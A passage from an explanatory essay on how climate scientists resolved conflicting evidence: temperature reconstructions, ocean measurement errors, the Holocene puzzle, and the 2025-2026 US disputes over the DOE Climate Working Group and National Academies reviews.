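The next large effort came from PAGES 2k, an international network of scientists who study the climate of the past 2,000 years. In 2013 it published separate reconstructions for seven continent-sized regions, made by regional teams using different methods. Nearly all showed a slow cooling that ended in the late nineteenth century. The warm and cold periods did not coincide around the world, so no single set of dates marked a global Medieval Warm Period or Little Ice Age. The average temperature across the regions was higher from 1971 to 2000 than at any other time in nearly 1,400 years. The group later corrected errors in its Arctic data, including some that McIntyre had pointed out.

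For its 2019 reconstruction, PAGES 2k applied seven statistical methods to the same collection of records. The methods ranged from simple averaging and scaling to a technique that combines proxies with climate model output. All seven produced similar rises and falls from decade to decade, and in all of them the fastest warming over periods of 20 years or more came in the second half of the twentieth century. This agreement largely answers the criticism that one faulty method created the hockey stick. It is much weaker evidence that the data are sound, because an error in a shared record could affect all seven results.

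A companion study by Raphael Neukom and colleagues mapped the results and found that, for more than 98 per cent of the globe, the warmest period of the past 2,000 years fell in the twentieth century. Earlier warm periods had peaked at different times in different places. The medieval warmth recorded in Europe was real, but it does not show that the whole world was warm then.

An experiment led by Ulf Büntgen showed in 2021 that choices about method still matter. Fifteen research groups received the same tree-ring measurements and worked separately to reconstruct summer temperatures. All found cooling after large volcanic eruptions and strong recent warming, but their curves differed in how much past temperatures varied. The satellite teams' results differed because of the same structural uncertainty.

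The IPCC's conclusions changed along with the research. In 2001 it had singled out one decade and one year. In 2007 it compared 50-year periods and judged the second half of the twentieth century likely the warmest in at least 1,300 years. In 2013 it judged 1983 to 2012 likely the warmest 30 years in 1,400, with medium confidence. The 2021 assessment focused on the rate of change, expressing high confidence that global surface temperature had risen faster since 1970 than in any other 50-year period of at least the past 2,000 years.

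The graph in the 2021 summary for policymakers again showed a single reconstruction, this time one published by PAGES 2k in 2019. In 2024 Jan Esper and other specialists in past climate objected that the IPCC had repeated its mistake of 2001. They argued that one curve hides how much competent reconstructions differ, especially in the size of past temperature swings. The objection is fair, even though the 2019 curve combined seven methods and used far more data than the original hockey stick.

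### What changed about the shaft

Newer reconstructions have a less even shaft than the original, with sharp cold spells after groups of volcanic eruptions. Some also show much larger temperature swings. North's committee had already noted two reconstructions with variations roughly twice as large as in earlier ones, as von Storch's simulations had suggested they might be. The reconstructions differ mostly in how cold the coldest centuries were, which researchers still disagree about.

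Later reconstructions still show slow cooling before the industrial era, and they still find that recent decades were warmer than the medieval peak. The comparison has also become easier because the world has kept warming. Mann and colleagues compared the Middle Ages with the 1990s. The IPCC reported in 2021 that 2011 to 2020 was 1.09 °C warmer than the late nineteenth century, while North's committee had put twentieth-century warming at about 0.6 °C. A reconstruction could now underestimate medieval warmth by several tenths of a degree without changing the result.

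In 2024 Esper, Max Torbenson and Büntgen revived, in a narrower form, the claim about single years, which the committee had trusted least. They compared the summer of 2023 with 2,000 years of tree-ring estimates for land north of 30 degrees north. That summer was 2.07 °C warmer than the average summer of 1850 to 1900, and more than half a degree above the upper limit of their range for natural variation. The margin is large enough to allow for much of the uncertainty in the estimate for any single year. But the comparison is still between a thermometer reading and tree-ring estimates, and it covers only summers on northern land.

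## Conflicts over ocean heat, sea surface records and the Holocene

The satellite and hockey stick disputes involved politicians and official reviews, so they may not be typical of how climate scientists deal with conflicting evidence. Five other conflicts offer a comparison, four about ocean measurements since 1900 and one about the past 10,000 years.

### The ocean cooling of 2003 to 2005

The ocean absorbs more than 80 per cent of the heat from global warming, so a cooling ocean would be hard to reconcile with a warming planet. Lyman, Willis and Johnson (2006), in *Recent cooling of the upper ocean*, reported that the top 750 metres had gained 8.1 × 10²² joules from 1993 to 2003 and then lost 3.2 × 10²² joules by 2005. Dividing the loss by the number of seconds in two years and the area of the Earth gives the rate of cooling:

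3.2 × 10²² J / (6.3 × 10⁷ s × 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m²) ≈ 1.0 watt per square metre

Satellites that measure the energy entering and leaving the Earth showed the opposite. NASA's *Correcting Ocean Cooling* describes a surplus that had reached about 1.4 watts per square metre by the end of the 1990s and had not changed since. The two estimates differed by about 2.4 watts per square metre. Sea level was also still rising, although water contracts as it cools. Melting ice could have explained the rise, but satellites that detect shifts of mass from changes in gravity found too little melting. Takmeng Wong, who worked on the energy measurements, said his team told Josh Willis "diplomatically" that the signs pointed to an error in the ocean data.

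Lyman and colleagues had checked whether gaps in coverage could explain the cooling. They took complete satellite maps of sea height, which depends partly on the heat below, and kept only the places where instruments had measured temperature in a given year. The resulting error in the global average was far smaller than the cooling. They also repeated the calculation without Argo floats, a new network of drifting robots that measure temperature as they rise from depths of up to 2,000 metres. They still found cooling, though less of it and with much larger error bars, and they also found cooling when they used only the floats.

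In February 2007 Willis added another year of data, and almost the whole Atlantic appeared impossibly cold. He compared the ocean readings with satellite sea levels, which led him to a group of faulty floats and then to a second problem in older instruments. *Correction to “Recent cooling of the upper ocean”* (Willis, Lyman and colleagues, 2007) attributed most of the cooling to these two errors, in equal parts.

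Willis, Lyman and colleagues (2008), in *In Situ Data Biases and Recent Ocean Heat Content Variability*, explained how each error arose. Some floats from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution matched temperatures with the wrong pressures, so cold deep water appeared closer to the surface. These floats produced only about 8 per cent of Argo profiles, but most of them were in the Atlantic, and their readings between 400 and 700 metres were on average more than 0.5 °C too cold.

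The older instruments were expendable probes dropped from ships. A probe has a thermometer but no depth gauge, so analysts calculate its depth from the time since it hit the water. The probes fell more slowly than the formula assumed, which made the calculated depths about 2 per cent too great. At 500 metres the error is 10 metres, so if the water cools by 0.01 °C per metre, the reading is 0.1 °C too warm for its assigned depth. As floats replaced probes, the average measured temperature fell even though the ocean had not cooled.

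With all the data, the upper ocean seemed to lose 7.7 × 10²² joules from 2003 to 2006. Without the faulty floats the loss was 4.1 × 10²² joules, and with only the good floats it was 0.4 ± 1.8 × 10²² joules, which is not a significant change. The original checks had missed the problem because the float-only estimate included the faulty floats. Lyman and his colleagues had also subtracted each estimate's own average before plotting it, which hid that the probes showed a much warmer ocean than the floats did. They calculated the sampling error carefully, but that calculation could not detect an error shared by many instruments of the same type. The early checks on the satellite temperature record had the same limitation.

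The correction raised estimates of ocean warming for other years too. Catia Domingues and her colleagues applied a correction for the probes to data from 1961 to 2003 and found that warming water had contributed 50 per cent more to sea level rise than earlier estimates had suggested. Large swings in estimated ocean heat around 1980 also mostly disappeared. Lyman and his colleagues had considered climate models flawed for not showing such swings. Sydney Levitus, whose team had compiled the historical data, warned against assuming that all the remaining swings were errors, since models don't reproduce El Niño well either.

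### The drop of 1945

Global surface temperature appeared to fall by about 0.3 °C just after the Second World War. *A large discontinuity in the mid-twentieth century in observed global-mean surface temperature* (2008) drew attention to the drop. David Thompson, of Colorado State University, wrote it with colleagues including John Wallace, who had chaired the 2000 panel on satellite temperatures. They first removed the effects of El Niño and of winds that carry heat between land and ocean. Skeptical Science's *A new twist on mid-century cooling* explains that this made the drop stand out more clearly, so neither effect could be the cause.

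The drop appeared in sea temperatures but not in air temperatures over land. During the war most of the sea readings came from American ships, which mainly measured engine intake water. After August 1945 about half came from British ships, many of which used uninsulated buckets. Because buckets give cooler readings than intakes, the change in ships made the sea appear to cool suddenly.

Scientists had offered physical explanations for the weak cooling between 1940 and 1970, including pollution that reflects sunlight. Part of that cooling turned out to be an error in the data. Mike Hulme, a climate scientist at the University of East Anglia, told the Science Media Centre that the finding was a good example of the value of continually re-testing theories and data.

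The correction can raise or lower the estimated warming, depending on the starting year. Lowering the wartime readings increases the estimated warming since the early 1940s, while raising the bucket readings of the late 1940s reduces the estimated warming since the late 1940s. The estimate for the whole century hardly changes, because the correction affects only the middle of the record.

Eighteen years later, researchers were still working on the correction. Sandford and Rayner (2026), in *Addressing the World War 2 Warm Anomaly in HadSST.4.2.0.0*, measured how far the war years stood out in the Met Office's sea surface record:

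wartime anomaly = average for 1941–1945 − ½ (average for 1936–1940 + average for 1946–1950)

The record had a wartime anomaly of 0.21 °C. Duo Chan and Peter Huybers, the same Huybers who had criticized both sides of the hockey stick dispute, had estimated that the true value was between −0.01 and 0.18 °C. The Met Office produces 200 versions of its record, each with different assumptions about measurement errors. The anomaly was too large in every version where wartime intake readings were assumed to be less than 0.2 °C too warm. Sandford and Rayner therefore raised the lower limit of the assumed error from 0 to 0.2 °C and kept the upper limit at 0.5 °C. They also corrected a set of Japanese readings from which someone had dropped the digit after the decimal point. This correction made the 1930s about 0.1 °C warmer. After these changes, the wartime anomaly was 0.11 °C.

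That result doesn't independently confirm the new range, because Sandford and Rayner chose the range to bring the anomaly closer to the expected value. Their only justification was that the few early studies of intake errors were too small to rule it out. Corals and upper-air measurements provide better support, as they indicate a large El Niño between 1939 and 1942. This would have warmed the years just before the war years, making the war years stand out less. The main US sea surface record, ERSST, still has an anomaly of 0.20 °C.

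### The slowdown after 1998

In 2013 the IPCC reported that the surface had warmed by 0.05 °C per decade from 1998 to 2012, compared with 0.12 °C per decade since 1951. Most climate models had predicted faster warming, and the slowdown became known as the "hiatus" or "pause".

Karl, Arguez and colleagues (2015), in *Possible artifacts of data biases in the recent global surface warming hiatus*, attributed much of the hiatus in surface warming to changes in how NOAA's sea temperatures were measured. According to PCIC, a Canadian climate research centre, an updated record gave a global warming trend of 0.086 °C per decade for 1998 to 2012, just over double NOAA's earlier figure.

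One cause was the spread of drifting buoys, which give readings about 0.12 °C cooler than those from ships. If the buoys' share of the readings rose by 20 percentage points over 15 years, the average would fall by 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024 °C, or 0.016 °C per decade, even if the sea's temperature stayed the same. NOAA had also stopped correcting ship readings after the early 1940s because it assumed that ships no longer used buckets, but some still did. Extending the ship correction accounted for nearly half of the increase in the trend for 2000 to 2014, and correcting for the buoy offset accounted for about a fifth.

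Critics raised two scientific objections. *Has NOAA ‘busted’ the pause in global warming?* (Curry, 2015) carried a critique arguing that the new trend was an outlier, because temperature records for the air above the surface showed no such warming. But the 1998 El Niño warmed the troposphere more than the surface, which lowers any tropospheric trend that starts in that year. The satellite teams' trends also differed from one another by almost as much as the revised surface trend. The Cato Institute made the better-founded objection that the revised trend for 1998 to 2014 was still lower than in about 97 per cent of 108 model runs.

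The accusation of manipulation came mainly from politicians and the press. Lamar Smith, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, subpoenaed NOAA's internal emails in October 2015. In February 2017 John Bates, a retired NOAA scientist, alleged that Karl had rushed the study and had not followed the agency's rules for archiving data. The Mail on Sunday, a British newspaper, reported this as evidence that manipulated data had duped world leaders. Bates told E&E News that the issue was the release of a paper that had not disclosed everything properly, not tampering with data. The newspaper's regulator later ruled against the article.

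By then Zeke Hausfather and colleagues had tested the revision in a paper published in January 2017. They built separate sea temperature records from buoys, Argo floats and satellites. Each used only one type of instrument, so a changing mix of ships and buoys could not affect the trend. All three agreed better with NOAA's new record than with its old one. Since 2000 the ocean had warmed by about 0.12 °C per decade in the new record, compared with 0.07 °C in the old one. The buoy record shared data with NOAA's, but the satellite and float records were largely independent of it. Because the comparison tested the result itself, it was much better evidence against manipulation than a review of emails could have provided.

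The correction raised estimated warming but did not fully explain the slowdown. In 2016 John Fyfe and colleagues, among them Michael Mann and Benjamin Santer, argued that the slowdown in the early 2000s was real and partly caused by natural cooling in the Pacific. So the critics were right that measurement error did not account for all of the slowdown, although the old record had exaggerated it.

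Newer records differ less on the longer trend. In *Choosing the Right Sea Surface Temperature Dataset*, Chan, Kent and colleagues (2026) report that most of the latest records, including one based only on satellites, show the sea surface warming by 0.14 to 0.15 °C per decade from 1982 to 2023. But many researchers still use old versions. HadISST1, released in 2003, doesn't correct ship readings after 1950, yet it was among the most cited sea surface records in 2025.

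### The cold ocean of 1900 to 1930

Scientists found the next error by using land and sea temperatures separately to estimate the same quantity. Sippel, Kent and colleagues (2024), in *Early-twentieth-century cold bias in ocean surface temperature observations*, estimated the average temperature of the whole globe once from land stations alone and once from sea readings alone. They used climate simulations, in which the global average is known exactly, to find out how much weight to give each location. For each month since 1850 they used only the places that had real measurements and chose the weights β that minimized

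Σ(T − Xβ)² + λΣβ²

Here T is the simulated global temperature and X contains the simulated temperatures at the measurement locations. The second term penalizes large weights so a few noisy locations cannot dominate, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The team then applied the weights to the real measurements.

The land and sea estimates agreed closely in most periods, but from 1900 to 1930 the sea estimate was on average 0.26 °C colder. The differences between the two in 602 climate simulations were much smaller over periods that long, so natural variability was unlikely to explain the gap.

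Because the weights also came from simulations, the method could have failed if all the models were wrong about how land and sea temperatures vary together. Two checks didn't have this weakness. At 99 coastal locations with both land and sea data, measured sea temperatures fell relative to those on nearby land between the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Corals and other natural records, including the PAGES 2k reconstructions, showed no comparable cooling worldwide.

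Buckets were again the likely cause. Canvas buckets, which were replacing wooden ones, insulate the water poorly, so evaporation cools it more. American observers had instructions to keep the thermometer in the water on deck for at least three minutes. Readings probably from American ships were more than 1 °C below the modern average, compared with about 0.5 °C for British ships. The standard corrections changed slowly and used the same assumptions worldwide, so they could not account for rapid changes in the mix of national fleets.

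Correcting the error would lower the estimated warming from 1900 to 1940, of which climate models had explained only about half, and remove much of the apparent cooling in the decades before. Estimated warming since the late nineteenth century would hardly change. By 2011 to 2020 it was 1.06 °C in the land estimate and 1.10 °C in the sea estimate.

John Kennedy, who had led work on the Met Office record that Sippel's team tested, accepted that its sea temperatures had been too cold. He and Timothy Osborn wrote in *Revised historical record sharpens perspective on global warming* (2024) that revising the estimates could improve understanding of global temperature change. Chan, Gebbie and Huybers (2025) then found support for this cold bias in the difference between day and night readings. Sun and air change the temperature of water in a canvas bucket more than in a wooden one, so the size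 of the daily cycle helps identify which type of bucket was used. They concluded that ships had mostly switched to canvas by the early 1900s, two decades earlier than scientists had commonly assumed.

Researchers still disagree about how to make the correction. By 2026 only two major groups of records had been corrected, both by using land temperatures to adjust sea surface temperatures. Sandford and Rayner warned that this makes the land and sea records dependent on each other. Agreement between them can then no longer confirm either. The Met Office record remains independent of land data, but it still contains the cold error.

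Agreement among the older sea records had also been misleading. Chan, Kent and colleagues, who include the makers of several rival records, note that every sea surface record in the IPCC's 2021 assessment had the same cold anomaly. The teams had worked separately, but they used much of the same raw data and similar correction methods.

### Ten thousand years of cooling or warming

The fifth conflict concerns the Holocene, the warm period that began 11,700 years ago, after the last ice age. In 2013 Shaun Marcott and colleagues combined 73 records, mostly from ocean sediments, and found that the world had cooled by about 0.7 °C between 5,000 and 200 years ago. A year later Zhengyu Liu and colleagues showed that three climate models simulated a warming of about 0.5 °C over the Holocene. The reconstruction and the simulations differed by roughly 1 °C.

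The models warmed because ice sheets were shrinking and greenhouse gases were increasing. Carbon dioxide rose from about 260 to 280 parts per million over the past 7,000 years. The standard approximation for its effect on the Earth's energy balance gives

5.35 × ln(280/260) ≈ 0.4 watts per square metre

This is enough to make a long natural cooling puzzling unless something else outweighed it. Liu's team suggested that both the proxies and the models might be wrong.

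Researchers suspect that the proxies are biased toward one season. Early in the Holocene, the Earth was closest to the sun during the northern summer, but now it is closest in January. Northern summers have therefore received less sunlight since then and winters more, with little change in the yearly total. Many proxies come from plankton that grow mainly in one season. If most proxies recorded summer temperatures, they could show cooling even while the yearly average was rising.

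Samantha Bova and colleagues tried to remove this effect in 2021. In simplified form, they treated each proxy record as

proxy temperature = yearly average + k × seasonal sunlight

They estimated k from the previous warm period, about 125,000 years ago, when seasonal sunlight changed more strongly and greenhouse gases and ice sheets were fairly stable. After they subtracted the seasonal part, the Holocene records showed warming of the sea surface between 40°S and 40°N, as in the models. But if the yearly average had also followed the seasonal sunlight in that earlier period, their method would have removed a real change along with the false one. In 2022 Thomas Laepple, Marcott and two colleagues objected to the assumption that the relationship between seasonal sunlight and sea surface temperature was simple and linear.

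Some evidence from land supports Bova's conclusion. In 2018, Jeremiah Marsicek and colleagues found from pollen at 642 sites that North America and Europe warmed until about 2,000 years ago. But temperature estimates from pollen are also uncertain, and records from two continents are not enough to determine the global average.

Alternatively, the models may leave out something important. Six thousand years ago, grass and shrubs covered much of what is now the Sahara, and forests grew further north. Plants are darker than sand or snow and absorb more sunlight, but many simulations used modern vegetation throughout. In 2022 Alexander Thompson and colleagues added the earlier vegetation to a climate model, which then produced a warm period in the middle of the Holocene, followed by cooling. This shows that a missing process could reverse the models' trend. The size of the actual effect depends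 on how much vegetation there was, which scientists know only roughly.

Darrell Kaufman and Ellie Broadman weighed both explanations in a 2023 review. They found support for a mild peak in global temperature in the middle of the Holocene, which favours the proxies, but concluded that the conflict needed more research. It remains unresolved in 2026. The outcome affects how unusual today's warmth is, though perhaps only to a limited degree. In 2020, Kaufman and other colleagues estimated that the warmest two centuries of the Holocene were about 0.7 °C warmer than the nineteenth century. The 1.1 °C of warming reached by 2011 to 2020 is above that estimate but within their range.

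### Which side was wrong

| Conflict | Lines of evidence | Size of the gap | Main cause | Effect on estimated warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean heat, 2003–2005 | Ocean thermometers against satellites | About 2.4 watts per square metre | Faulty floats and warm-biased probes | Raised |
| Drop of 1945 | Sea against land | About 0.3 °C | Change from engine intakes to buckets | Depends on the starting year |
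| Slowdown after 1998 | Surface record against models | Revision raised the trend by over 0.04 °C per decade | Ship and buoy errors, with natural variability | Raised |
| Cold ocean, 1900–1930 | Sea against land | 0.26 °C | Probably canvas buckets | Lowered for 1900–1940 |
| Holocene | Proxies against models | About 1 °C | Unresolved | Unresolved |

In the first four conflicts, researchers found errors in the ocean measurements, usually where one instrument or fleet had replaced another. Not all the corrections raised estimated warming, but they generally brought the measurements closer to the models. That could mean the models were mostly right, or that researchers look harder for errors in data that disagree with the models. Even after correction, the trend during the slowdown was lower than most models had predicted, so finding a measurement error doesn't prove the models right.

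These five cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they cannot show how often each side is wrong. Instrument errors are easier to document than model errors, because a faulty float can be traced by its manufacturer and serial number, and a change of fleet can be dated. An error in how models represent vegetation or rising moist air is much harder to isolate. The models may be at fault in the conflicts over the Holocene and the tropical troposphere, which both remain unresolved.

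## 2025 and 2026: disputes over who reviews the evidence

Researchers argued mostly among themselves about the evidence from buckets, floats and plankton. In 2025 the US government reopened the argument about climate evidence as a whole, and much of the dispute was about who should review that evidence.

That spring Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five researchers to write a report on greenhouse gases and the American climate. Three had taken part in the earlier conflicts: John Christy and Roy Spencer, who make the UAH satellite record, and Ross McKitrick, who had challenged both the hockey stick and the climate models. The others were Judith Curry, a climate scientist formerly at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Steven Koonin, a physicist who had worked in the Energy Department under President Obama. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated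 federal law, judge rules* (2026) reports that around the same time the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists who were working on the next National Climate Assessment, which Congress requires.

The Energy Department published the Climate Working Group's report on 29 July 2025. On the same day, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to revoke its 2009 "endangerment finding". The finding states that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, and it was the legal basis for regulating them. The proposal cited the group's report 16 times, according to the University of East Anglia.

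### The case for a separate group

The group's report concluded that warming from carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. In *Some Thoughts on Our DOE Report*, Spencer (2025) listed among the report's main points that the climate models used for energy policy are unfit for that purpose, and that nobody knows how much of the warming comes from human emissions. In the same article, however, he wrote that recent warming was probably mostly due to carbon dioxide.

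Spencer called the group a "Red Team" and wrote that the "Blue Team" had had its say since the late 1980s. In his account, the IPCC's early assessments were tentative and open to everyone, but the organization later stopped inviting sceptics such as Christy to be lead authors. He also blamed funding, arguing that almost all climate research depends on government money and that Congress pays scientists to study problems, not to report that there is no problem.

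McKitrick (2026), in *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report*, defended the group's process by comparing it with the IPCC's. He wrote that the IPCC chooses its authors in private and forbids reviewers to share drafts until the final version is published. His group published its draft for anyone to criticize, and expected the department to publish the comments before the authors answered them. He also wrote that the five authors had demanded and received complete editorial independence, and never met the EPA staff working on the endangerment finding.

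The complaint about lead authors matters because they decide how much weight each study gets. But official reviews had included Christy, who sat on the National Research Council's panels of 2000 and 2006 and led a chapter of the government's 2006 assessment. McKitrick had reviewed many IPCC reports by invitation. The 2000 panel also brought Christy and Spencer together with three of their critics, whereas Wright's group included nobody who would have argued with them. A red team can still be useful if someone then weighs its report against the opposing one. The public comments and the group's replies might have done that, but the group never finished replying.

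### Outside reviews

In the month allowed for comments, more than 85 climate experts organized themselves and wrote a joint review led by Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University and Robert Kopp of Rutgers University. Dessler and Kopp (2025), in *Summary for Policy Makers*, accused the five-person group behind the report of misrepresenting research and citing it selectively throughout. Carbon Brief, a British climate news site, collected similar complaints from the scientists whose fields the report covered, and noted that the group had written it in two months.

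The American Meteorological Society published a statement on what it called five foundational flaws in the report. In *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, Curry (2025) called the statement "pathetic" and inappropriate for a professional society, and objected that the society's executive committee did not represent its members. Whether the committee speaks for the members is a fair question, but raising it does not answer the criticisms.

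The National Academies began a self-funded review in August 2025, without a request from Congress or a federal agency. They published their report in September, in time for the EPA to consider it. They concluded that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that stronger evidence now supported it. The review covered greenhouse gases and their effects on health and welfare, and was not a line-by-line check of the working group's report.

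In an email quoted by RealClimate, McKitrick had imagined the Academies concluding that his group's report made some valid points but was "unfortunately biased". RealClimate took this to mean that he had come close to seeing what was wrong with the report. The email could equally show that he expected an unfair review whatever the group wrote.

### The lawsuit

That email became public because of a lawsuit. On 12 August 2025 two advocacy organizations, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires committees advising the government to meet openly and include a balance of views. Environmental Defense Fund (2025) complained that the Energy Department had concealed the group's existence for months and had chosen all five members for their scepticism.

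The department dissolved the group on 3 September. Two weeks later Judge William Young denied the plaintiffs a preliminary injunction because they had already commented on the report and could challenge any later rule based on it. But he rejected the department's argument that the law did not apply to the group. In January 2026 he ordered the release of 19 disputed emails in full, including the names of people who had read the draft before publication, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*.

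On 30 January Young declared that the group had been a federal advisory committee and that the department had broken the law. The journalist Lisa Friedman reported that the department had not denied failing to hold open meetings or to assemble a balance of viewpoints. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* quotes Young's finding that the group had given substantive advice and recommendations. McKitrick maintains that nobody asked the group for policy advice and that it gave none.

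Young decided that releasing the documents was a sufficient remedy and did not annul the report. He ruled on how Wright had formed the group and did not assess the group's science. The EPA still revoked the endangerment finding in February 2026, by then relying on the legal argument that Congress had never given it authority over greenhouse gases. McKitrick points to a footnote in the final rule where the agency says it did not rely on his group's report.

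### Did the stratosphere warm?

One claim in the report concerned the satellite measurements that Christy and Spencer had worked on since 1990. Scientists treat a warming troposphere below a cooling stratosphere as a "fingerprint" of human influence. Section 5.5 of the report stated that the stratosphere had warmed since 2000, that climate models did not show this warming, and that it was "not apparently consistent with the anthropogenic fingerprint". If that were right, it would weaken one of the best arguments that humans are causing global warming.

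The report cited Benjamin Santer's work in support of the claim. Santer objected within two days, and in February 2026 he published a test of the claim with Susan Solomon, David Thompson and Qiang Fu, who had devised the method for removing the stratosphere's influence from the mid-tropospheric record. *Modeled and Observed Stratospheric Temperature Changes* (Santer, Solomon and colleagues, 2026) divides the stratosphere into several layers. In the lowest, from about 15 to 20 km, ozone loss caused much of the earlier cooling. That cooling weakened as ozone began to recover after the Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted the chemicals responsible. Strong cooling continued in the middle and upper stratosphere. The models reproduce both the weakening in the lowest layer and the continued cooling above it.

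Slides from a March talk, *New Developments in “Fingerprint” Studies with Atmospheric Temperature* (Santer, 2026), compare satellite data with the model average for each layer. Neither shows any warming between 25 and 50 km since 2000. The report's claim in Section 5.5 was about the lower stratosphere but was worded as if it applied to the whole stratosphere.

The slides also outline the fingerprint test itself. In simplified form, it gives each year a score:

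s(t) = Σ F(x) · T(x, t)

F(x) is the change that models predict at each latitude and height x, and T(x, t) is the temperature anomaly that satellites measured there in year t. Where the two have the same sign, their product is positive, so the score rises as the real atmosphere comes to resemble the prediction. Santer fitted a trend to the scores for 1986 to 2025. He then calculated many 40-year trends in the same way from thousands of years of simulated climate without human influence. The real trend was far larger than any that natural variability plausibly produces.

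This result depends on models simulating natural variability about right, and one dispute about the tropical troposphere is whether they simulate the Pacific's slow swings correctly. To explain the observed pattern, however, those swings would have to strongly cool the stratosphere up to 50 km while warming the air below for 40 years. It is hard to imagine models missing natural variability of that size and pattern.

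The report had some evidence to support it. The lower stratosphere over the southern subtropics warmed between 2002 and 2022, and changes in air circulation can explain the warming. A scientist could fairly have asked whether models reproduce that regional change, but Section 5.5 made a much broader claim.

### Koonin's figure

In early February 2026, Koonin, Christy and McKitrick debated Dessler at the Civitas Institute of the University of Texas at Austin. In *Koonin’s Continuing Calumnies*, Gavin Schmidt (2026) described the event as a rehash of the report. Koonin went further than the report, however, by showing a graph in which the tropical lower stratosphere had warmed strongly and the models had not reproduced the warming. He told the audience that the models had "a fundamental misunderstanding" of how the atmosphere warms.

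Santer and his three co-authors, now joined by Dessler, replied in August in the journal *Earth's Future*, comparing models with satellite records at six heights over the tropics. RealClimate's *Koonin’s Temperature of the LOL Stratosphere* (2026) reports that the satellite trend in the tropical lower stratosphere was within 0.1 °C per decade of zero, while the observed trends in Koonin's graph averaged about 0.27 °C per decade. Over 25 years, the satellite trend would add up to at most 0.25 °C, and the average in Koonin's graph to nearly 0.7 °C.

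The paper's acknowledgements record Christy's confirmation that the data in the graph were wrong. It is unclear how the error arose. Christy's confirmation matters because he had shared the platform with Koonin and has processed these satellite data for more than 35 years. But Koonin's graph was unpublished and was not in the Energy Department's report, so Christy was not conceding that Section 5.5 was wrong. The case against that section depends on the comparison by height.

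The August paper also shows that the temperature trend in the tropical lower stratosphere is small, and that simulations without human influence produce trends of the same size. The trend in this layer is therefore evidence neither for nor against the fingerprint. The warming below it and the cooling above it are both clearly distinguishable from natural variability.

Neither paper refutes the group's other criticisms of the models, including Spencer's claim that models warm the tropical troposphere too fast. A model can predict the right pattern of warming and cooling and still exaggerate the warming, and simulations that use observed sea temperatures suggest that many models do.

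Santer's papers leave the group with a claim to correct or defend. Spencer had promised in July 2025 that the group would correct any mistakes. McKitrick's article appeared three days before Santer's first paper and does not discuss the stratosphere. In it he explained that the group had not answered its critics because court-imposed conditions barred its five members from acting together, replying to the public comments or publishing a revised report. He wrote that they were working through the criticisms individually and would finish if the law allowed. The court's rulings only partly explain the lack of a reply, since the department had dissolved the group before Young ruled on anything. In late February the uncorrected report was still on the department's website.

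### Complaints against the National Academies

The Academies faced accusations of bias too. On 3 September 2025, two weeks before their greenhouse gas report appeared, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Marcia McNutt, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, about what he regarded as a partisan review. The Academies handed over some documents, and in August 2026 Comer demanded others that he said they had withheld. In a statement carried by Watts Up With That?'s *Comer Demands National Academy of Sciences Turn Over Withheld Documents* (2026), he argued that the documents already produced showed that the work was meant to influence Congress, the courts and federal agencies, so his committee needed to understand sources of bias and possible conflicts of interest.

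When the Academies announced the review, McNutt had said they were undertaking it because federal policy should rest on the best available evidence and a fresh look at the research would give policymakers and the public an up-to-date account.

Comer has a point about the timing. A member of Congress requested the 2006 hockey stick review, whereas in 2025 the Academies chose the question themselves and worked to the EPA's deadline. It is reasonable to ask how they picked the panel. But Congress founded the National Academy of Sciences in 1863 to advise the government, so wanting to influence policy is not in itself a sign of bias. Evidence that the panel had ignored relevant studies, or that its members had undisclosed financial interests, would be much more serious.

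A second Academies report came under pressure before its release. A 15-member panel was reviewing extreme event attribution, the study of how much climate change has made a particular heat wave, flood or storm more likely or more severe. Cities and states are suing oil companies over such disasters, and one lawsuit seeks more than $51.5 billion. Hiar, Clark and Harvey (2026) found in *Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report* that Argus Insight, a political research firm, had sent at least nine records requests to universities where panel members worked. Two people left the panel because of the scrutiny. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House science committee, wrote to the Academies in April that the report "will likely influence significant litigation and policy decisions".

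The critics complained that the Academies meant the report to help the plaintiffs. A spokesman, William Kearney, replied that the panel was working independently and following the usual procedures, including peer review. The panel's chair, James Hurrell, now at Colorado State University, had challenged the UAH satellite record in 1997. The 252-page report, published on 16 July, found that research linking climate change to individual disasters had grown stronger over the past decade. It listed lawsuits among the uses of that research but did not endorse them. "We don't advocate for any particular application," Hurrell said (Harvey and Hiar, 2026, *National Academies finds growing evidence linking climate change to disasters*).

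The requests for panel members' correspondence had a legitimate purpose, because readers of the report would need to know if any members had been advising lawyers in these cases. But while emails can reveal a conflict of interest, they cannot show whether a heat wave study is right. The same is true of the Climate Working Group's emails, which the group's opponents obtained through the courts. McIntyre, by contrast, asked Mann for data and code, which he could use to find errors in the calculation.

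### Amending a finished assessment

In late August 2026 the White House science office proposed amendments to the Fifth National Climate Assessment, which came out in 2023. The administration had taken the assessment offline in the summer of 2025. The amendments concern RCP8.5 and two similar scenarios, in which greenhouse gases increase greatly for the rest of the century.

In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario, had become increasingly implausible and that scientists should stop presenting it as the expected outcome of current policy. But the 2023 assessment used several scenarios, including ones with low emissions, and researchers also use extreme scenarios to study what large warming would do. Changing the scenarios would affect projections of future damage, but not the temperatures that satellites and thermometers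 have already measured.

The experts consulted for Climate.us' *Climate experts respond to the government's plan* (2026) doubted that the amendment was necessary or objective, and questioned whether it complied with federal rules for highly influential scientific assessments. Former leaders of the government's climate research programme objected in Climate.us' *A response from former USGCRP leaders* (2026) that the original authors had worked openly, through several rounds of public review, and that nobody had told them which science to consider. The public had about two weeks to comment on the amendment, until 9 September.

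## What settled the conflicts, and whether the method was fair

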